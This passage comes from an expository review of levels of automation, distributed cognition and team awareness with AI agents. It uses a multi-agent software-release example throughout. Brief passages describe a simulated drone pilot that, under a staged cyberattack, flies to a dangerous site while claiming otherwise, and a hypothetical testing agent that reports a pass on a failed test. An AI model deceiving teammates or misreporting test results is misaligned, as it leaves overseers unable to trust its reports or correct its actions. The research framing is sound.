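Another approach is to classify the route from an AI's output to an action. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) does this for public templates on n8n, a platform for building automated workflows. In some templates the model's output triggers an action directly, while in others it first passes through a programmed condition or a human reviewer. In the rest, the model only drafts or summarises text. Under this classification, the release function would have two entries, the 950 changes that pass through a programmed condition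 and the 50 that pass through the engineer. These entries would describe the function much better than "level 5" does.

It would still need to record who can stop the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which draws on the four stages to discuss how people and AI divide research, points out that a critic may find a problem without having the authority to halt the workflow. For example, the testing agent might correctly report that the second-currency change fails a test, but the release agent might still publish the change because the reviewing agent has passed it.

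## The dispute over whether automation levels predict performance

A level that describes a function badly could still be useful if it predicted how well the people and machines would perform, because a designer could then compare levels before building anything. The disputed prediction is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

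The main evidence that automation levels predict performance is an analysis that pooled 18 experiments. It is much less certain that they predict the performance of trained crews running a plant, and researchers disagree about the few relevant studies.

### Kaber's article and the replies

David Kaber, who had drawn up a scale of automation levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, published *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2017. The journal ran a special issue of replies in 2018. The engineering news site EE World lists some of the criticisms he noted: designers should never use some of the levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question. He also acknowledged that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results.

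Kaber wanted to repair the framework by adding detail. He wrote in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) that designers need descriptions of how people respond to various levels of automation. For example, he thought SAE's Level 3 for cars should involve the human more in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), replied that it might be time to drop the framework. More detailed levels would need far more data on human performance, which researchers had been requesting since the 1950s without getting it. Kaber had defended levels as the best thing researchers could offer designers until a replacement was found. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this defense made finding one harder. Their objection is strong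 if designers trust the predictions, because a wrong prediction can do more harm than having none.

In other replies, Wickens defended stages and levels, and Endsley called the level of automation a key aspect of designing autonomous systems. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original ten levels, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines. He expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

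This doubt goes back at least to 1997, when Sheridan chaired a debate on the motion that nobody can ever rationally divide functions between humans and machines. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises the debate. If the motion is right, a level of automation can still help a team discuss a design, but the team has to try the design out to learn how it performs.

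### Results from professionals

Only four of the 18 pooled experiments included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the four separately, with a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means that more automation went with a better outcome, and −1 means that it went with a worse one. These are the figures for routine performance and situation awareness:

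| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No figure |

Only the pilots did better at routine work with more automation, and none of the three studies with a figure for situation awareness showed a loss. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the ranking counts two levels as tied when a study found no statistically significant difference between them, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

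*Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concludes that student novices can stand in for experts when researchers look for workload problems in nuclear control rooms. This gives some support for using students to study workload, but none for using them to study how an experienced crew shares information.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners had tried levels and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies that set a strict hierarchy of automation levels for pilots. After some experience, they concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist, because pilots choose the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently, in many combinations. The airlines then let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found levels useful, and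 nobody said yes.

### The control-room studies

Jamieson and Skraaning lost faith in level of automation modelling for their own reasons. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Three took place in Halden's simulated control rooms and one in a French simulator.

In the first study, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts searched the performance data, video and interviews for operators who had lost track of what the plant was doing, and picked out 17 probable cases for closer study. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. However, the level of automation was high throughout, so the study can't show whether the operators would have done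 better or worse with less automation.

The second study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios, each of which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these labels against records of what the equipment had done. One index added up the activity of the automatic controllers, protections and programs, and subtracted the occasions when an operator did the work by hand. Another used durations instead of counts. The indexes disagreed with one another and with the experts, and almost any classification was possible. This is a serious problem for prediction, because researchers must agree on the level of automation before they can test how it affects performance.

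The other two studies, both run around 2002, were controlled experiments on computerised procedures, which guide operators through a series of steps and can carry out some of them.

Participants in the French experiment worked individually. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers in one passage and as licensed operators in another. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), but the level of automation had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. The degrees of freedom would fit a sample of only six people, each working at three levels. Participants also didn't have to use the procedure system, which makes the lack of an effect even harder to interpret.

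The last experiment is the most relevant to shared work because it used eight crews of licensed operators. Each crew worked with manual procedures and with three degrees of automation. The results were mixed:

- **Response time and task performance** showed no significant effect.
- **Workload** showed none either.
- **Situation awareness** improved with more automation (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05).
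- **Operators' own ratings** went the other way. With more automation, they reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop (F(3,63) = 5.12).

The evidence that situation awareness improved is weaker than the reported effect size suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning give a partial eta-squared of 0.30, which is roughly the share of the variation that the level of automation explains after setting other factors aside. But the F value implies only about 0.11. The larger figure may come from a separate test for a straight-line trend that they mention elsewhere.

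The crew also probably wasn't the unit of analysis. If each of the eight crews had one score at each of the four levels, the second number in brackets after F would be (4 − 1) × (8 − 1) = 21. It is 63, so the analysis probably used several scores from each crew, such as one for each operator. Such scores can measure how well each member understood the plant, but not whether the member who noticed a problem told the one who could fix it.

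### Whether it was a fair test

Jamieson and Skraaning published the crew experiment in 2019 and concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues raised five objections.

Their most important objection is that the fault was in the simulated plant rather than in the automation. A valve didn't close, but the procedure system kept working. A tool that helps operators deal with faults should help with a stuck valve, and a more automated tool may help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the tool itself would have to stop working or recommend a wrong step. In the release function, the equivalent would be a testing agent that reports a pass when the test failed, rather than a payment outage that the agent helps diagnose.

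They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were in the current state. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure on the grounds that it had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in an experiment on teamwork. Those results show that it measures something, but perhaps not what an operator needs to know when a tool fails.

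The third objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, which fitted the model. The fourth is that eight crews may be too few. In a simple comparison of two levels across eight crews, a difference must average about 1.2 times its standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected, so a moderate loss of performance could easily go unnoticed.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning stated in 2019, so nobody could compare routine work with failures. Yet their 2018 table had given the same experiment a zero for routine performance.

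These objections succeed against the strong conclusion, but they don't show that the prediction holds for complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies with real operators existed when they pooled the 18 experiments, and they call the matter open. Even a better experiment might not find that level alone predicts performance. Slides hosted by NASA describe the same trade-off but add that transparency, which helps people see what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems. Two systems at the same level could therefore perform quite differently.

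### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the valve raises the wider question of what counts as automation failure, because the lumberjack effect depends on a clear distinction between working and failed automation. In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader definition of automation failure and a classification of its types. Several researchers responded in the same journal in 2024.

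Some researchers wanted to classify failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, note that the new classification sorts failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, to help people design training. They add a classification based on whether a person is acting from practised skill, following a rule or reasoning from knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the automation communicates to a flight crew, since accidents can happen even when the automation performs as designed. This seems to have happened at San Francisco, where the autothrottle had stopped controlling airspeed and no one in the cockpit noticed.

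Others considered larger systems. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), places failures in a system of many people and machines and asks how it responds as a whole. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), points to the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand.

The release function shows why the boundary between routine operation and failure matters. The reviewing agent catches 12 of the 20 faulty changes each week and passes the other 8. If the company bought it knowing that it would catch 60%, the agent is working as specified, but for the on-call engineers, the automation fails eight times a week. An experiment comparing "routine" weeks with "failure" weeks would first have to choose one of these views, and the level of automation would give no basis for choosing.

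### Two alternatives to a single scale

In 2012, years before Kaber's article, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy. The board proposed a framework that starts from the capability the military wants, identifies which decisions and other mental work to delegate to a human or a computer, and makes the trade-offs across the whole system visible. One part of the framework covers the echelons of an organisation, from the vehicle's operator up to the commanders. The board reasoned that as individual agents and roles become more autonomous, coordination between them becomes the critical issue.

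This framework suits the release function better than an automation level does, because it would lead the company to ask what the on-call engineers need from the approving engineer. No level assigned to either of them covers that. But the board was advising on how to manage programmes, and a framework that prompts better questions doesn't necessarily predict performance better.

Shneiderman keeps the idea of a scale but uses two. Shneiderman separates the amount of automation from the amount of human control, so that a design can have a lot of both:

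| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Complex, poorly understood tasks that need creative decisions |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps | Airbags, pacemakers |

He doesn't want every design in the top right corner, since an airbag, for example, has to act before anyone could approve it. He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that its manual didn't describe and that pilots hadn't learned to override, whereas an aircraft that let pilots engage reverse thrust in the air would give them too much control.

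The second axis corrects the mistaken assumption that more automation always means less human control. If the company let the engineer change the reviewing agent's criteria or pause all releases, she would have more control, but the level of automation would stay the same because the agents would still do the same work. However, Shneiderman supports the idea mainly with example designs rather than experiments that compare positions on the grid.

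"Human control" is also a single quantity, so, like a level of automation, it doesn't describe work in which people have different amounts of control. For example, the approving engineer might be able to pause every release while the night shift can't pause any.

### Crews and shifts

When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represents them all. They also asked whether one crew member should communicate with an agent privately or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation.

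The second question also applies to the release agent. It could ask the approving engineer for permission in a private message or in a channel that the on-call engineers also read. It works at level 5 for her either way, but the on-call engineers would know that the payment code had just changed only if the agent used the shared channel. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that choices about dividing work concern the people who commission and sponsor a system as well as those who design and use it. Here, somebody with authority over both groups of engineers would have to choose the channel.

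Researchers could test such a choice by keeping the automation level constant and changing only who sees the messages. The release agent could publish the same faulty change shortly before a shift ends, and researchers could time how long the next shift takes to find and reverse it. Each pair of shifts would count as one observation, however many engineers it contained, so a study with eight pairs would have only eight observations, as did the study with eight crews.

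## Distributed cognition and the work group as the unit of analysis

Counting a pair of shifts as one observation makes the group the object of study, rather than the individual engineer. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) made the same choice when studying navigation teams on US Navy ships. He argued that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the members, and that these properties depend on how the group organises its work.

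In this view, called distributed cognition, a group and its tools can together remember, compute and decide in ways that no single member does. (Distributed situation awareness is a similar idea about a team's grasp of what is going on.) If Hutchins is right, a designer who wants to automate one person's job has to find out what that job does for everyone else.

### How a navigation team finds its position

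For most of a voyage, one person can do a ship's navigation. Near a port, the ship needs a new position every few minutes, which may be too much work for one person. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten people did it on the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. They usually repeated this cycle every three minutes:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument with a compass scale. They read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction from the ship.
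2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it.
5. From time to time, the team compares the result with radar and other instruments. The navigator and an assistant supervise throughout.

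The observers don't have to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't have to see the landmarks. The information changes form at each step, from a view of a landmark to a number, a spoken report, a log entry and a line on a chart.

The third line makes errors visible. Suppose an observer misreads the bearing of a landmark 4 kilometres away by 3 degrees, which puts the line about 200 metres out (4,000 × sin 3° ≈ 209). Two lines would still cross at a point, but the wrong one. With three lines, the triangle they form gets bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong.

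Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. But the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors themselves, so an outsider who saw only the final positions would not have suspected many. According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person needs four things to catch an error:

- access to the error or some sign of it
- knowledge of what the result should look like
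- attention to spare
- a perspective from which the error stands out

Perspective matters because the observer who reads a bearing can treat it as just three digits, while the plotter has to treat it as a direction.

### How a cockpit "remembers" its speeds

Before landing, an airliner slows down in stages. At each stage, the crew has to extend the slats and flaps, which reshape the wing so that it produces enough lift at lower speeds. The right speed for each stage depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the two pilots of an MD-80 keep track of these speeds.

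About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum speed for manoeuvring with no slats or flaps out, and 128 knots as the landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial. As the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next slat or flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever.

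By then, the pilots only have to see how close the needle is to the bug, which is easier than recalling a number and less vulnerable to interruptions. Hutchins therefore says the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, because the crew creates a record inside it, keeps it and later acts on it. He denies that the bugs improve the pilots' own memory.

Before landing, both pilots also check the record by comparing their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. But suppose the first pilot had opened the booklet to the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake. The two dials would match each other and the card, because both pilots had copied the speeds from it. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight display, a few inches above where the card usually sits. Several checks that rely on the same source therefore catch little more than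 one check would.

### Following one faulty change

Hutchins's method is to choose a piece of information and follow it through the group. At each step, the researcher records what form the information takes, who produced it, and who else can see or hear it.

Take one of the eight faulty changes that reach customers each week without the approving engineer seeing them. The product manager has agreed with a colleague in finance that the shop will round the total of each order in the second currency to a whole unit. The information then goes through these forms:

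| Form | Content | Who sees or hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Round the order total | Product manager, finance colleague |
| Written request | Round to whole units at checkout | Product manager, lead agent |
| Plan | Round item prices to whole units | Lead, coding and testing agents |
| Code | Rounds each item, then adds them up | Coding, testing and reviewing agents |
| Test result | All tests pass | Testing and reviewing agents |
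| Verdict | Low risk, publish | Reviewing and release agents |
| Announcement | Second-currency payments are live | Product manager |
| Complaint | Customer paid 33 instead of 32 | On-call engineer |

The customer bought three items at 10.60 each. They add up to 31.80, which rounds to 32, but the code rounded each item to 11 and charged 33.

The lead agent introduced the mistake when it turned an ambiguous request into a plan. The tests couldn't reveal it because the testing agent worked from the same plan that was used to write the code, just as both pilots could set their speed bugs from the same wrong card. None of the agents that saw the code knew the rule, and the product manager, who did, never saw the code. The on-call engineer has only the complaint, which mentions neither the rule nor the code.

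None of this affects the level of automation at any step. The company could fix the problem by having the lead agent send the product manager a sample order with its total before any coding starts. She would probably notice the 33 at once, although she might have read "round item prices" without objecting. As Hutchins argues in a passage excerpted in *Communication* (2020), verbal descriptions typically fail because they give people the wrong kind of structure rather than too little.

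### What automating one position can remove

Suppose the Navy replaced the two bearing observers with cameras that sent bearings directly to the plotter. In the four-stage model, this would be a high level of automation for acquiring information, which Parasuraman and colleagues accept if the machine is reliable. The cameras might well misread fewer bearings than tired sailors.

However, the recorder would no longer repeat the bearings aloud, and people nearby catch many errors by listening. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that team members seemed to take responsibility for their own jobs and for every other part of the process they could contribute to. They could catch more errors when they could see or overhear more of the work.

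The cameras would also take away the first job of a navigator's career. Novices on these ships started by gathering bearings and later moved on to processing them, so the people who received the data had usually once collected it. That experience helped them work out what had gone wrong and explain it to the novice. Nobody seems to have planned this overlap, so a designer could easily remove it without noticing. The plotters' skills would be unchanged when the cameras arrived, but ten years later the ship might have plotters who had never taken a bearing.

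Someone who overhears the work can catch errors that others miss. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, 12.5% of errors get past all of them, compared with 25% for two people. A machine that replaces the third person therefore has to halve the number of errors made just to keep the number of undetected errors the same. Real colleagues are not fully independent, so the loss would usually be smaller, but a comparison of one sailor with one camera would leave it out completely.

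The same could happen in the release function. Suppose a junior engineer used to test changes at a desk near the product manager and had overheard her talking to finance about order totals. A testing agent would run far more tests but would not have heard that conversation. The company might also later have no experienced testers to promote to approving engineer.

Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts made a related argument about aircraft carrier flight decks in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993). They defined collective mind as a pattern in how people's actions fit together. Each person contributes to the work, keeps the whole operation in mind, and adjusts to what it needs. When people do this with care, which Weick and Roberts called heedful interrelating, the crew makes fewer errors and can make sense of unexpected events. By this standard, a coding agent that completes its own task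 perfectly but never considers the invoice code is a poor team member.

### When early communication makes a group worse

Hutchins used a computer simulation to test a version of the idea that everybody should hear everything, and found that more communication is not always better.

Each simulated individual was a small network of linked beliefs. As Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*, beliefs that fit together strengthen each other and beliefs that conflict weaken each other, until the network settles on a consistent interpretation of the evidence. A single network already shows some confirmation bias, discounting evidence against its first interpretation. When the networks could influence one another from the start, the bias usually became more extreme, because each network was under pressure to agree with the others as well as to fit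 the evidence.

When Hutchins also made the networks more persuasive, the groups rushed to an interpretation and hardly responded to later evidence, according to passages from his book in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020). When the networks communicated less, those that differed in their starting beliefs, evidence or internal links were likely to reach different interpretations, so the group as a whole explored more possibilities.

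Exploring different interpretations is useful only if the results reach whoever decides. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), a set of excerpts, covers groups in which one network, representing one person, has the authority to choose. If the others can't communicate with it, the group's decision is just that individual's. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which somebody had interpreted the situation correctly but the person in charge never heard about it. If the others report to the authority but not to each other, the authority follows the overall weight of their opinions.

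These results come from simple networks, and a different model can suggest the opposite. In the preliminary results of *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016), simulated scientists who shared no information did worst. Groups that always shared information were as successful as those that sometimes did, and often faster. Hutchins's simulation therefore shows that early communication can harm a group, but not how often this happens.

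Some evidence also comes from AI agents. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), groups of agents repeated 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one person had given before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups when the model ran in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

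Shao then hid the agents' messages from each other. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, which fits Hutchins's account. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, perhaps because each agent could solve such a famous puzzle alone. But Shao then made the messages visible again and replaced the usual letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". With these changes, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

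The company could use this if it had two reviewing agents. Each would record its verdict before reading the other's, and the engineer would receive both. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it may not help much if both agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Shao's agents were also solving a puzzle, so the percentages may be quite different for code review.

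### Whether the group itself thinks

Some critics doubt that cognition is literally in the group. Shalizi argues in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a hostile review of Hutchins's book, that the chart is an external aid for the person in charge of the plot and does not represent anything for the ship. He finds nothing in Hutchins's evidence that couldn't belong to one person's mind, and he thinks ordinary cognitive science, in which individuals solve problems with the help of tools and colleagues, could explain all of it.

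The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, thought Hutchins hadn't gone far enough. The landmarks that the observers sight are the work of engineers and mapmakers, so Latour saw no clear boundary between a thinking team and the world outside. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) later proposed studying the whole cultural setting of thought instead of local examples of minds extended by tools. This seems closer to Latour's view.

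Shalizi is probably right that the fieldwork is inconclusive. One person does the navigation for most of a voyage, so the team isn't doing a kind of computation that no single person could do. But the company doesn't need to claim that a group can do such computation. Every row of the table above concerns particular people, agents and documents, as Shalizi would want, and no single row explains the fault.

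### From description to design

A more practical objection is that the method produces few design rules. Shalizi considers most of the findings close to common sense and points out that they come from one task on a couple of ships in one navy. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* tries to turn the fieldwork into a pattern that designers can reuse. It notes, for example, that placing workstations close together lets senior staff oversee and assist the others. The suggestion is sensible, but it doesn't specify how close the workstations should be.

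Seifert and Hutchins admit that they know no way to quantify the trade-offs. Some ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the team's work but did none of the calculations. The evaluator caught errors, but often later than someone doing the calculations might have, and the team had one fewer person to do the work. Letting people overhear each other also helps them catch errors but distracts them. If the company copied the product manager into every message about code, she could see 1,000 changes a week but would have no time to read them. The method helps a company think of changes such as the sample order, but the company has to try them to find out whether they work.

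Fieldwork also takes a lot of time and expertise, and few companies could study their own work as thoroughly as Hutchins studied cockpits. He observed more than 100 flights over six years for the research behind the cockpit paper. He also held a commercial pilot's licence and had completed the training course for the Boeing 747-400.

Software work is easier to trace because agents' messages, code and test results are usually already on file. The logs would still omit the conversation with finance, and they would show who could have read a message but not who did, so somebody would have to interview the people involved. If each trace took four hours, tracing all 20 faulty changes a week would take 80 hours, but tracing two would take 8. One of the two should be a change that somebody caught in time. On the *Palau*, the errors that never reached the final position showed which people and habits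 the team relied on, and the company needs to know the same about its own team before it automates anyone's job.

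## Team situation awareness and shared mental models with AI teammates

When the customer complains about paying 33 instead of 32, the on-call engineer has to work out quickly what is going on. She needs situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US scientific advisory body, divides into three levels, following Mica Endsley:

1. **Perception.** The engineer sees that people paying in the second currency are complaining about their totals.
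2. **Comprehension.** She works out that a change published that afternoon rounds each item before adding them up.
3. **Projection.** She expects the overcharging to continue until somebody reverses the change, and to get worse when a sale starts at midnight.

This is clear enough for one person. When several people and agents share the work, researchers disagree about who has to be aware of what, and even about where the awareness is.

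### Three accounts of a team's awareness

For Endsley, a team's situation awareness is good to the degree that every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If the on-call engineer needs to know the rounding rule and doesn't, the team falls short even if the product manager knows it. Members need the same awareness only where their responsibilities overlap, and Endsley calls this part shared situation awareness.

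Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, instead place awareness in the whole system, much as Hutchins did with memory. In their example, a handheld analyser shows a dangerous level of gas, and the firefighter carrying it pauses in a doorway. The incident commander, who never reads the analyser, sees the pause and orders the crew back to their vehicles. Each party, including the device, has different information, and the crew gets out because that information is complementary. Stanton and colleagues think that giving everybody the same picture can direct attention to the wrong things, and that it may be enough for each person to know where to find information.

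*Team Cognition as Interaction* describes Nancy Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition, which treats thinking as an activity that a team carries out through its members' interactions. Researchers should therefore measure team cognition by studying the team as a unit rather than by adding up what each member knows.

Endsley and Stanton both expect people in different jobs to need different information, and Endsley has replied that critics of her model misunderstood it. But she and Stanton still disagree about whether a fact in a log counts as part of the team's awareness before anyone reads it.

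Suppose the release log mentions the payment change, but nobody on the night shift has read it. The three accounts suggest different ways to study the shift and different ways to help it:

| Account | How to study awareness | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Pause the work and question each person | Telling the on-call engineer about the change |
| Stanton | Map who or what holds each fact, and who can get it | A log she can search quickly |
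| Cooke | Create a problem and watch the team deal with it | Practice at working with the day shift |

The company could test these accounts against each other by giving several shifts the same fault and varying only what they know in advance, how good the log is, or how much they have practised. If two shifts had the same knowledge and log but one was consistently faster, that would favour Cooke's account.

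The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This supports measuring individuals' situation awareness, but it isn't conclusive because the count excludes studies that looked for a link and found none.

### Measuring a shared mental model

Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, while a mental model is more lasting knowledge of how something works, such as what the release agent does with a low-risk change. Team members share a mental model to the extent that they agree about the equipment, the task, how they work together, and each other's abilities. The National Academies report that both the similarity and the accuracy of members' models contribute to good teamwork.

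One way to measure the two is to ask each member to mark which things lead to which. Similarity is the number of links that two people both mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Accuracy is the same calculation with an expert's correct map in place of the second person. Here are two engineers' maps of the release function:

| Link | Approving engineer | On-call engineer | Correct map |
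|---|---|---|---|
| Approval leads to release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High risk score leads to the engineer's queue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low risk score leads to a quick human check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low risk score leads to release unread | No | No | Yes |
| Rollback stops agents from making similar changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollback changes nothing until somebody tells the lead agent | No | No | Yes |

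The two engineers mark the same four links, so their similarity is 4/4 = 1. But only two of those links are correct, and their map and the correct one contain six distinct links in total, so each engineer's accuracy is 2/6 = 0.33. If the company trains only the on-call engineer, her accuracy rises to 1 and the similarity between the two engineers falls to 0.33. A manager who tracked only similarity would think the training had made the team worse.

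An agent could fill in the same map, but its answers might not match what it does. Asking people to predict the agent's behaviour in particular cases, and then running those cases, would probably work better. The company would have to repeat the exercise whenever it installed a new version of the agent, since the change could make an accurate map wrong.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

Cooke, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues studied what happens when software takes over one job in a team of three. The team flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator supplied the route, the pilot controlled the aircraft, and the photographer negotiated the altitude and speed for each picture, then told the others whether the picture was good. They communicated by text.

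McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of pilot, with ten teams for each:

- a synthetic pilot, which was a program built on a computer model of human thinking
- an inexperienced human
- an experienced experimenter, who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time

Teams with the experimenter did best. Over whole missions, teams with the synthetic pilot performed as well as teams with the inexperienced human, but were less efficient at individual targets, where teams lost points for slow work and bad or missed photographs.

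In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) trace the difference to how the teams exchanged information. The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed but didn't anticipate what the others needed. Teams with this pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it, while both kinds of all-human team did the opposite. Volunteering information was associated with better performance. The human members also adapted to the pilot's habits, and coordination suffered across the whole team. In the release function, a coding agent that answers questions about rounding but never raises the subject could similarly make engineers less likely to raise things themselves.

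The experiment can't show how much of the experimenter's advantage came from the script, because the experimenter was also the more experienced pilot. A team scored 1 for team awareness if it overcame an unexpected obstacle and 0 if it didn't. This scoring fits Cooke's theory, but it can't be used to test whether awareness helps teams overcome obstacles.

Some of the trouble may come from what people expect of software. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, the pilot was always a human participant, but in half the teams the other two members believed the pilot was a program. Those teams planned less and were less efficient at targets, even though they liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload.

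A third experiment put 20 teams through ten missions, with an experimenter imitating the synthetic pilot. Sometimes a screen lost information, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate a need. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while claiming otherwise. Over time, the teams overcame more of the screen failures but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they handled the attack badly. Evidently, people don't always get better at dealing with an agent's mistakes as they gain experience with it.

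Today's language models interpret ordinary messages far better than the synthetic pilot, which could malfunction when a message was ambiguous. But even a model that interprets every message correctly can fail to send a colleague information she needs.

### Shared memory and approval gates

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used language models for all the members of a team, including the humans. The study gave teams 38 archaeology questions to answer from data files, such as the century in which copper use first peaked. It used the software from *Collaborative Gym* (2024), in which a simulated person can give feedback, work on the task or wait.

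Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated people. One had instructions to concentrate on data analysis and the other on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. Kotalwar and colleagues tried two kinds of help:

- **Shared group memory.** Before starting, the team wrote down who knew what, how to divide the work, and what evidence the answer needed.
- **Approval gates.** Certain actions needed a particular member's approval before they took effect.

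In the full version, the team used its shared memory to decide which actions needed a gate and who should control it. In a simpler version, the researchers assigned the gates by type of action. There were 13 arrangements in all, and three runs of each on 38 questions make 1,482 sessions. The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. These are the average scores for the teams:

| Team | No added help | Memory only | Assigned gates only | Memory and chosen gates |
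|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without help, the largest team did worst, although it exchanged the most messages. On the copper question, for instance, a simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request. The agent answered the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. In a run with memory and gates, the analyst checked the criterion before the agent revised its calculation, and the team reached a supported answer.

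The gain from 0.63 to 0.76 is promising but uncertain. The scores have standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so if they were independent, the difference of 0.13 would have a standard error of about 0.08 and be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Both arrangements used the same 38 questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. The best team's lead over the agent alone is 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

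One drawback was that the largest team sent about 18 messages per session with memory and gates, compared with 6 without. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the answer, the agent alone had the highest average (0.28, against 0.23 for the best-scoring team), though these differences are small compared with their standard errors.

Real people might behave quite differently from the simulated ones, who could see the team's messages but, unlike the agent, could not see anyone else's past actions. A real analyst would probably look at what the agent was doing, so the setup may exaggerate how badly teams do without help.

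Still, the idea is easy to try. The company could record that the product manager is the person who knows how prices should work, and require her approval for any change that affects what customers pay. If she had been shown a sample total at that step, she could have stopped the rounding mistake.

### Whether people and AI do better together

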